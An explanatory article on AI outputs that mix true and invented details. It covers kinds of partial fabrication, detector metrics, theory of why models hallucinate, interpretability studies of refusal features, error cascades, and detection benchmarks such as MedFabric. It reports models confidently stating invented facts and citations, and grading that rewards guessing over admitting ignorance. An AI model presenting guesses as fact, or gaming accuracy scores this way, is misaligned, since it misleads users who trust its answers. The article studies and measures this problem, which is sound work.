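# Detecting AI outputs that mix true facts with plausible fabrication

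## What is a partly fabricated answer?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Its output tends to read smoothly whether or not it is true. When a model presents as fact something that is false or that its sources do not support, researchers call it a hallucination. The term is loose, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), because the error has little in common with human hallucination.

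A partial fabrication is an output in which some details are true and checkable and at least one detail or connection is invented. Often only a small part of the answer is wrong. When asked how the European Union works, one model wrote that the EU has its own currency, the euro, and that 19 member states use it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists the number as an error because the annotators put it at 20, but the rest of the sentence is correct.

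A total fabrication describes something that does not exist, though it may include real details. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a reference to an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatars in virtual environments, with a volume number and page range. The journal named in the reference is real, but the fabrication is still total because there is no such article for the details to describe correctly or incorrectly.

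Researchers locate the false part of an answer by splitting the text into atomic claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines these as short sentences that each carry one piece of information. The euro sentence contains three: the EU has its own currency, the currency is the euro, and 19 member states use it. Two are true, so the sentence scores 67%. Splitting a text, checking each claim against evidence and averaging the results is called decompose-then-verify, and *FactCorrector* (2026) still uses the same formula. Min and colleagues found that 40% of sentences in biographies ChatGPT wrote in 2023 mixed supported and unsupported claims.

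Kalai and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a single plausible falsehood makes the whole output a hallucination. A biography with 49 true claims and one invented criminal conviction would be a hallucination under this rule, but would score 98% by averaging, which gives every claim the same weight.

Both conventions also need something to check against. Min and colleagues judge support relative to a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts results into supported, contradicted and undetermined, and attaches a date to world knowledge because facts can change, as the number of euro countries does when another one joins. For a single detail checked against a record, the corresponding results are match, conflict and missing.

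An AI output can include a true detail that is missing from its source. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took a news summary that mentioned Belfast and added a description found nowhere in the article. One version called Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", another "a city in America". They label the first a factual hallucination and the second a non-factual one. Under the labelling rule in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), correct extra details are not hallucinations. The United Kingdom version would therefore be an error in one dataset but not in the other. It is not a partial fabrication in either, because the added detail was not invented.

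### Six kinds of mixture

The simplest mixture is a true statement with one detail changed. Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year. According to Min and colleagues, Wikipedia lists the award as Pitcher of the Week. The player, the league and the existence of an award are all correct, but comparing the award with the corresponding line of Hacker's record is enough to reveal the error. A change this small can also reverse a statement's meaning. *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a statement about the risk of death in patients with head injuries becomes one about patients without them.

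Changed details are a common kind of error. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked errors in the answers of three models. Wrong names, dates and other entities made up 48.3% of the errors they found. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) classifies 58.9% of the errors in one Arabic model's output as factual contradictions and 11.1% as invented content.

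A check of an unsupported addition finds no evidence for it, rather than evidence against it. In an example from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, a model asked for three important inventions of the twentieth century named the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device". The airplane and the automobile pass a check that they exist, although the automobile dates from the 1880s and would fail a check of its date. A search for the chromoflare device finds nothing, which is weaker evidence of fabrication than a conflict with a source. How much weaker depends on where one has looked. Min and colleagues counted as unsupported a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, because neither Wikipedia page mentions the other. This is a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't refute it. Mishra and colleagues accordingly separate invented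 things, such as a "famous airplane kick" credited to the footballer Lionel Messi, from statements that no available source could settle, such as that Messi sings to his family in his free time.

A false combination joins details that are each true, but of different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) includes a model's biography of John Hemming, which describes a historian and explorer born in 1935 who studied at Clapham Grammar School and earned a physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford. Wikipedia supports each claim, but for three different people called John Hemming. Someone checking the claims one at a time would accept the whole biography. To find the error, they would have to compare all the claims with one person's record, which requires entity linking (deciding which real person, work or thing a piece of text refers to).

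True facts can also mislead when their order is changed. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. In the original story, Mike's violence comes before the breakup and before Amy goes out with another man, John. In the rearranged version, Amy's outing with John comes first and seems to have provoked the violence. Each event took place, so each passes when checked on its own, and a checker can find the change only by comparing the two sequences.

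Whether a rearranged story is false or merely misleading depends on its wording. It is false if it puts "then" between the outing and the violence, because the events did not happen in that order. If it only places the two sentences side by side, readers are left to infer a causal link themselves. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods, because a claim can be logically sound and still lead readers to infer more than its premises support. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. By that definition, the rearranged story is misleading in either wording.

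The last two mixtures involve references. The cited source may not exist, or the citation may misidentify it, which is a reference failure. A model may also cite a real source for something the source does not contain, which is a content-grounding failure. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which a citation with correct bibliographic details accompanies the claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA actually requires answers that do not change over time. Finding this conflict requires reading the source, because a library catalogue would only confirm that the bibliographic details are correct.

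A hybrid reference is a citation that mixes real and invented bibliographic details, such as a real identifier attached to an invented record. Ansari describes a reference to a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" that carries a valid preprint number. The link opens a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who only checks whether the link works might never notice the mismatch, but comparing the title and authors in the reference with those on the linked page reveals it.

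A real answer can combine these mixtures, and one error can lead to others. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that expanded the "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". The system then wrote an internally consistent explanation of the wrong subject, which a reader from outside the field could easily have believed.

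### Falsity and intent

Words such as "fabrication" and "lie" suggest a purpose, which is sometimes known when the speaker is a person. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), a paper on human liars, cites two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars built their false statements from events they had experienced. It places statements on a scale from wholly true to wholly made up. A partly fabricated answer from a model would fall somewhere on the same scale, but we can't tell from its position why the false part is there.

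Whether models fabricate on purpose is mostly unanswered. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) write in *DECOR* that measuring whether a model knowingly chose to deceive is still an open problem when an observer can see only its text. Their system instead scores visible distortions: omitted facts, fabricated or altered facts, changes of subject and vague language. Ansari uses "deception" in the title but sorts the citations by observable features, and the only evidence of what produced them is the text and the verification notes.

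Some test sets contain errors that researchers told a model to make. Zheng and colleagues had a model write events in scrambled order, and Kwok and colleagues had one insert a single wrong detail into a correct medical answer. Because these errors come from the instructions, the data can test a detector but can't show that models deceive, or that they make such errors as often when nobody asks for them. Calling a detail invented therefore describes how the text relates to the facts, without implying a motive.

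### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain an invented detail. The base rate is the share of answers with an invented detail before any check, here 10%. The detector either flags an answer or lets it pass, and the hypothetical counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an invented detail | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
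| Contains none | 90 false alarms | 810 correct passes | 900 |

Recall is the share of fabrications that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half the warnings a user sees are wrong. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 59%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

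Accuracy would be a poor measure here. The detector classifies 890 answers correctly, or 89%, but a detector that never flags anything would classify 900 correctly, or 90%.

Macro F1 deals with this by computing F1 separately for each class and averaging the results. For the clean answers, precision is 810 of 830 and recall is 810 of 900, which gives an F1 of 94%. Averaging that with the other class's 59% gives a macro F1 of 76%. The detector that never flags anything scores 47%. On data split evenly between the two classes, always giving the same answer scores 33.3%, which Kwok and colleagues quote as the floor for their test.

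An average score can still hide uneven performance across classes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for a model that sorted 2,159 claims already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The model caught 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but recognised only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones, wrongly flagging the rest. These figures imply an F1 of about 0.94 for the false claims and 0.46 for the true ones.

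Many detectors produce a score instead of a verdict, so the user has to choose a threshold for flagging text. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct text gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one. If two correct texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct text has the better score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues use AUC to compare the scores of faithful summaries with those of their rearranged versions.

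Precision depends heavily on the base rate, but AUC does not. The detector in the table catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of clean answers. At those rates, if half of the 1,000 answers contain an invented detail, it makes 400 hits and 50 false alarms, and precision is 89%. If 1% do, it makes 8 hits and 99 false alarms, and precision drops to 7.5%. Test sets are often balanced by design, but a rate near 1% is quite possible in practice. Ansari reports that invented citations turned up in about 1% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

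Scores also depend on the unit annotators marked, which may be a whole answer, an atomic claim or a span of words. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against character, word, named-entity and sentence annotations, using the usual metric for each, and got scores ranging from 0.27 to 1.00.

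## Why do language models mix true and invented details?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not distinguish a token that states a well-documented fact from one that is merely plausible in context.

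Suppose a user asks for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation. The researcher's name and field appear together on hundreds of pages, so training makes words from that field likely after the name. The title may appear on one page or none. But the model has processed thousands of other dissertation titles, so the most likely continuation is a made-up title with the right form and in the right field. Similarly, a drug's name and purpose are common in text but the dose for a small child is rare, so a model can write a correctly formatted dose in milligrams without having learned the right number.

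In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about interactive machine learning, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning and games, from MIT in 2007. All three titles are believable for a machine-learning researcher but wrong. ChatGPT named the right university but was off by one year. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, each in the day-and-month format the prompt asked for.

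### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. One labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff of 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem links the two error rates:

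error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often training text is above the cutoff and how often the model's own text is.

The formula follows from the two kinds of error the test can make. If the test wrongly accepts a falsehood, the model has given that falsehood a probability above the cutoff, so it will sometimes write it. If the test wrongly rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other strings below the cutoff, and when falsehoods far outnumber truths, nearly all of it goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

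A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements must therefore get at least 19.5% minus δ wrong when it writes them. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

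The theorem also helps to explain which details go wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise errors even in words it has rarely seen. But learning a million birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's, because birthdays follow no such patterns.

For facts of this kind, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in training. Suppose a text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that 20% to estimate the chance that the next birthday someone asks about is missing from the text. A calibrated model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well reproduce some of the birthdays it saw once correctly, since they are used only to estimate how many are missing. The formal bound subtracts a few correction terms,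 which come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and 12 with one million, before counting miscalibration.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result and opened with the example of references to articles that do not exist. The 2025 version adds questions and the option of declining to answer. Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, including invented references copied into published bibliographies, so real error rates could be higher. The theorem also counts an answer as wrong if any part is false, so it doesn't show how true and false parts will combine. The mixture follows if we also assume that most answers need both common and rare facts.

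Missing knowledge doesn't explain every error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question in up to 30 wordings and under several settings. Some wrong answers became correct when the question was reworded without adding information, so the model had the fact but the original prompt failed to draw it out. Other answers stayed wrong throughout, but the model may still be able to produce some of those facts under a wording nobody tried.

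### Grading that rewards guesses

A model could avoid most of these errors by writing "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing therefore always gives a higher expected score than declining to answer, even for a birthday, where a guess has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The same rule favours a specific answer such as "September 30" over a vague one such as "sometime in autumn". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

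"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and declining to answer earns 0. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as for declining, so it should answer only if its chance is higher.

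*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models can say about people, places and other entities, shows how much the grading rule matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Grading that counts only correct answers would rank the two equal. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give Llama about 9 out of 100 and Gemma about −20. Frequent declining has a drawback too, since GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each left about half the questions unanswered.

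These results fit the argument, but they do not show that grading caused the difference between the two models. A causal test would train otherwise identical models under the two grading rules and compare their errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under the usual rules, and it is reasonable to expect developers who optimise for those scores to get more guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) name the incentive in the title of their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

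### When a familiar name suppresses refusal

Developers train chatbots to decline some questions, and researchers have looked inside models for what turns that behaviour off. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

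They also changed these features artificially, a technique called steering. When they raised the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictitious player it had previously declined to answer questions about. Raising the unknown-name feature also weakened attention to the name in the components that normally retrieve facts about it.

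In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline appear to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and answers suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in a question about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, the model named a seemingly random sport instead of declining.

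One of their examples is a partial fabrication. They asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy works on deep learning, and the paper is real and famous in that field, but he did not write it. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer.

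The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly in the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline to answer, and raising them in the Batson question made it hallucinate. These results are causal evidence that the features can determine whether the model answers. They also suggest that the error arose because the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact needed to answer.

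Other models can recognize a name without being accurate about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that the internal activity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) already separates famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly. Answering questions about the famous names without inventing details was still far from solved at that size, but models improved steeply at it up to 11 billion parameters.

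It is less certain how much these features affect answers in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues had to change them far beyond their usual levels to get clear effects, and raising the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the Gemma features. Strong steering raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%, but setting the same feature to a high value within its natural range raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

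Che and Li then paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's value from one question to the other. If the feature caused the refusals, copying its value should have transferred them too. Copying the unknown-name feature transferred 12% of the difference between the paired questions, and copying the known-name feature transferred 5%. Neither result was clearly above zero.

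A broader measure of familiarity, which combines activity across many features, did better in one of two tests on a Llama model. Copying it from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but copying it the other way removed only 7%, so other parts of the model must be able to produce a refusal without it. In Gemma, the first test reproduced 27% of the difference and the second removed 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to affect refusal, but the single features in the original study account for little of the effect, and the mechanism differs between models.

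*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In the model it studied, internal activity separated fake names from real ones perfectly, but steering along the direction that separated them barely changed the model's behavior and, if anything, made fabrication slightly worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the prominent name into the output and overwhelms the signal that the name is fake.

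In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten models for what determines whether a question gets an answer or a refusal. Just before the first word of the response, they compared the model's top score for a word that begins an answer with its top score for a word that begins a refusal. On 27% of unanswerable questions, the answering word scored higher. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

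Amplifying the components that favour declining to answer by up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate the unwarranted answers. Removing the components that favour answering also made the models answer more, so a simple contest between the two sets of components doesn't fully explain the behaviour. These experiments are causal, but Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions with no available answer, not wrong details in answers to questions that have one.

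### How one error leads to others

Once a model has written a false detail, it predicts the rest of the text partly from that detail. If it gives the wrong university in a biography, it may then add a supervisor, city and first job that fit that university, so the later details can be wrong and still agree with one another.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this on 111 wrong answers from three chatbots. They replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the benefit did not depend on the replacement being true. Perhaps any replacement interrupts a story that the first error started, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

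In the 111 cases that Sadi and colleagues examined, the first error came from missing knowledge, and what the model wrote there then affected the rest of its output. When asked for the missing fact by itself, the models gave it in only 2 cases. The common explanation that the model has the right fact available but can't use it because of what it has already written therefore fails here.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a second intervention. Models were more accurate early in long answers than late, but this could be because harder facts come later. To control for this, the researchers varied how much of the model's own earlier text was correct and compared accuracy at the same position in the same answer. The results suggest that later accuracy depends on earlier accuracy.

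The dependence may be stronger in larger models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in the smallest model of one family, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. After a supported claim, the chance that the next claim was unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. By these figures, the larger model followed an unsupported claim with another about half the time.

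That comparison can't fully separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the topic, although Chakrabarti found the same pattern within answers that contained both kinds of claim. Chakrabarti also intervened at points where a model's probabilities diverged sharply from a stronger model's, reducing the spread of the disagreement while holding its average fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This shows that the choice of words at those points affects later claims, though the method requires running a stronger model alongside.

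Systems that search the web and write long reports can carry errors through many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced which errors appeared to build on earlier ones. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of these earlier errors occurred in the first third of the work. The paper linked errors based on whether one claim follows from another, so the results are consistent with errors spreading but don't prove that correcting an early error would have prevented the later ones.

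### Search results about people with the same name

Searching for sources can supply the rare facts that a model lacks, but it creates another way to mix details. A search for a name may return pages about several people who share it. The model receives these pages as one long text and may write a false biography that combines a birth date from one page with a degree from another, because both can be likely continuations.

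Shared names are easy to find. Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, which referred to an average of 4.6 entities each. Even if a name referred to only two people, a model that chose each of four details at random from their pages would mix the two people in seven out of eight biographies. Real models use context to choose better, but they still need some clue that connects each detail to the right person.

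*AmbigDocs* (2024) gives models questions about a name shared by several entities, along with documents about those entities. It labels a response a "merged answer" if the response gives several of the possible answers without saying which entity each belongs to, and an "ambiguous answer" if it gives only one without identifying the entity. Either kind of response can be correct for entities with that name and still mislead the person who asked.

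Adding a false statement to a model's input can cause the model to repeat it, even when the model otherwise gets that fact right. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, among true but unrelated ones. Pythia, which uses the same attention mechanism as most chatbots, repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases at its largest size. Mamba, which has a different design but the same training data, did so in 566.

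The models in that test were told to answer only from the text, and the planted facts were false, whereas pages about two people with the same name can both be accurate. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a second person's page would add that person's details to an answer. A direct test would compare answers about the same person with and without the other person's page in the search results.

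## Are partly false answers harder to catch than wholly invented ones?

There is a good argument that partly false answers are harder to catch. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims and one is false. A reader who looks up three claims at random has a 15% chance of picking the false one, whereas looking up any claim in a wholly invented biography would reveal a fabrication. The true claims may also lead the reader to trust the false one.

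But true details can help a checker. They show which record to consult, and that record may contradict the false detail, which is stronger evidence of an error than a search that finds nothing.

The answer may also depend on whether "catching" a false answer means noticing that something is wrong, locating the false part, or correcting it. Someone might sense that a biography is unreliable without knowing which date is wrong, or find the wrong date without knowing the right one. A wholly invented reference has no true version to restore, so the reader has little to do beyond noticing that something is wrong.

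### One wrong word in a medical answer

Kwok and colleagues built the MedFabric test set to measure how well detectors catch very small errors. It contains 646 pairs of answers to medical questions. One answer in each pair is correct, and the other is usually almost identical but has one factual error, such as a changed name, number or negation.

In earlier medical test sets, people wrote the correct answers and models wrote the false ones, so a detector could succeed by recognising the style. On one of these sets, a simple classifier that looked only at words and word pairs told the two apart 88% of the time. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers before it inserted the errors. On the new pairs, the same kind of classifier did worse than guessing.

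The detectors had to label each answer as correct or fabricated. The researchers varied the evidence that two of the models received, with these results:

| Passage given to the model | GPT-4o, macro F1 | Qwen3-4B, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| The top search result | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| A wrong passage | 47.2% | 35.0% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. Without a passage, no detector did much better than GPT-4o's 60.2%, and a model trained on medical text scored only 34.3%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may know more of the answers without a passage. The paper's abstract describes a strong model that falls from 91% with the right passage to 35% with a wrong one, but those figures come from different models. With a wrong passage, GPT-4o fell to 47.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell to 35.0%.

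Kwok and colleagues say the scores in the last row are low because the wrong passage misleads the detector. Qwen3-4B's score is also close to the 33.3% it would get by giving every answer the same label. That could happen if the passage supported neither answer and the model rejected both.

The MedFabric study concludes that the quality of the evidence matters more for detection than the subtlety of the error. The size of an error had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether one representative detector caught it. The detector caught 73% of the errors that changed a single token and 60% of those that changed more than ten. But nearly all the errors in MedFabric are small, and none of the answers is wholly invented, so we can't tell from this test whether wholly invented answers are easier to catch.

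The kind of change made more difference. The detector caught 58.8% of changed negations, 66.2% of swapped names and terms, and 76.5% of changed numbers. It caught 82.4% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", although these made up only 2.6% of the pairs. A number is easy to check against the source, for example when the source gives a threshold of 60 and the answer gives 50. In the head-injury example, changing "with" to "without" leaves all the medical terms in place, so the detector has to work out the passage's claim about them.

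People also found the task hard. Three annotators with biomedical training each judged 120 pairs, and their majority vote reached a macro F1 of 53.3%. The abstract calls them expert clinicians, but the paper lists the lack of licensed clinicians as a limitation. For each pair, the annotators saw the question, a short excerpt from the source and both answers, in which software had highlighted the differing words. They only had to decide which version was true, but the excerpt often did not contain the fact they needed.

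The researchers then checked the 73 disputed pairs against the full source documents. After this check, they had confirmed an error in 85.8% of the fabricated answers in the sample. Most of the others contained added claims that the source neither stated nor contradicted. The near-chance score therefore reflects the material the annotators were given more than any limit on people's ability to find these errors.

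MedFabric's errors are also harder than average by design. The researchers kept only the false answers that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred to the correct ones, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary one-word error would go undetected. To test whether the pairs were hard only for GPT-4o, the researchers showed them to two Qwen models, once in each order. The models picked the false answer both times in 37.6% and 41.2% of pairs, while random guessing would do so in 25%. The pairs were hard for these models too, though both come from the same family. Yet when given the right passage, GPT-4o scored 91.3% on errors that had fooled it as a judge.

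Because a wrong passage does so much harm, Kwok and colleagues tried having the detector abstain when the passage looked unreliable. They mixed right and wrong passages in equal numbers and measured how many distinctive words each passage shared with the question. The detector's macro F1 rose from 61.0% when it answered every case to 74.2% when it answered only the half with the best-matching passages, 99% of which were the right ones.

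This test made bad passages unusually easy to recognise. The right passages had an average similarity to the question of 0.37 and the wrong ones 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In practice, a search might return a study of the same drug in a different group of patients, which would share many words with the question. Abstaining also leaves the other half of the answers for someone else to check.

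### Noticing, locating and correcting

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models introduce errors into Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. They then asked 14 models whether each text contained an error, which words were wrong and what the correct version was. An obvious error might be placing an Israeli music duo in Norway, while a subtle one might be changing a record's catalogue number from 20-1637 to 20-1638.

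On average, the models flagged 87.5% of texts with obvious errors, 76.7% of those with moderate errors and 81.6% of those with subtle errors, counting an answer of "uncertain" as half a detection. The rate may have been higher for subtle errors than for moderate ones because the texts with subtle errors gave the models more chances to notice something wrong. For some of them, the researchers had a model add further false details to a passage it had already altered. The passage with the wrong catalogue number contains six changes, and noticing any one of them is enough to flag it.

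These rates also leave out false alarms. Most of the models were between 50% and 70% accurate overall on a mix of altered and correct texts, so they must have flagged many correct texts too.

Locating the errors was much harder. For moderate errors, the average F1 for finding the wrong words was 39.5%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 84.9% accuracy on whole English texts and an F1 of 73.0% for locating errors. GPT-5.4 reached 71.3% and 42.9% on the same measures. This gap matters most for partly false answers, because a user warned about a long, mostly correct text still has to find the problem.

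Models could often fix the errors they located. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 86.0% of the English errors it located, and GPT-5.4 corrected 63.8%. The average correction rate was highest for subtle errors, at 81.7%. This may be because a model can detect a wrong last digit in a catalogue number only if it can recall the right number. But the correction rate excludes errors that the model never located, so a model that locates half the errors and corrects 80% of those fixes only 40% of the total.

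In one example, surrounding true details helped to expose the false one. A passage said that Samsung's TV service used the webOS operating system. One model's written reasoning included the facts that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung's televisions use Tizen, and this conflict exposed the error. This works only if the model has the relevant facts. Across the 14 models, those that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese also tended to be better at locating errors in Chinese text (correlation 0.83). Search results improved the models' detection, location and correction of errors, though weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it.

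Qiu and colleagues also tested wholly invented subjects, which allows a rough comparison. They generated encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that do not exist, such as lunar ceremonies in a "Kingdom of Virell". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of the 500 English descriptions, and GPT-5.4 did so for 92.0%. We can calculate from the published recall figures that both models called the rest false. GPT-5 Mini called 93.4% false and answered "uncertain" for the rest. None of the three models called any invented description true. The recall figures also show that GPT-5.4 gave a definite but wrong verdict on about 21% of the English texts about real subjects, counting both missed errors and false alarms.

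This supports the common belief, at least about noticing. But the set of invented subjects had no obscure real ones mixed in, so a model that flagged every unfamiliar subject as doubtful would have done just as well. The instructions also included a worked example that gave "uncertain" as the right response to a little-known novelist, which may have encouraged that answer. A user who gets that answer still can't tell whether the subject is invented or merely obscure.

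### Detectors that measure similarity

Some detectors compare the wording or general meaning of an answer with its source, without checking whether the source supports each claim. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) describes one that hides each word of an answer in turn and looks for a word in the source that would fit the gap. If nothing in the source fits well, it flags the hidden word.

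The detector was tested on 1,800 answers and news summaries by six language models, in which people had marked the errors. It found 75.8% of the text in evident unsupported additions and 82.9% in subtle ones. For contradictions of the source, it found only 15.8% of the text in evident ones and 18.3% in subtle ones. The figure for subtle contradictions is based on only 339 characters of text, but the gap between additions and contradictions is large for evident errors too.

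In one summary, the detector missed a contradiction. The source said that a pharmacists' association opposed laws that would require or prohibit pharmacists' participation in executions, but the summary said that the association had "urged" laws prohibiting their participation. The detector matched "urged" to "oppose" in the source and scored the match at 0.787, above the 0.68 needed to pass. Yamada and Arase think the similar wording around the two verbs probably raised the score. A wholly new claim has no such matching passage in the source, so it is easier to catch.

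In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), Sinha found a similar weakness in detectors that use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even if they disagree about a fact. Sinha set each detector's threshold to catch about 95% of false answers, then counted the correct answers it wrongly flagged.

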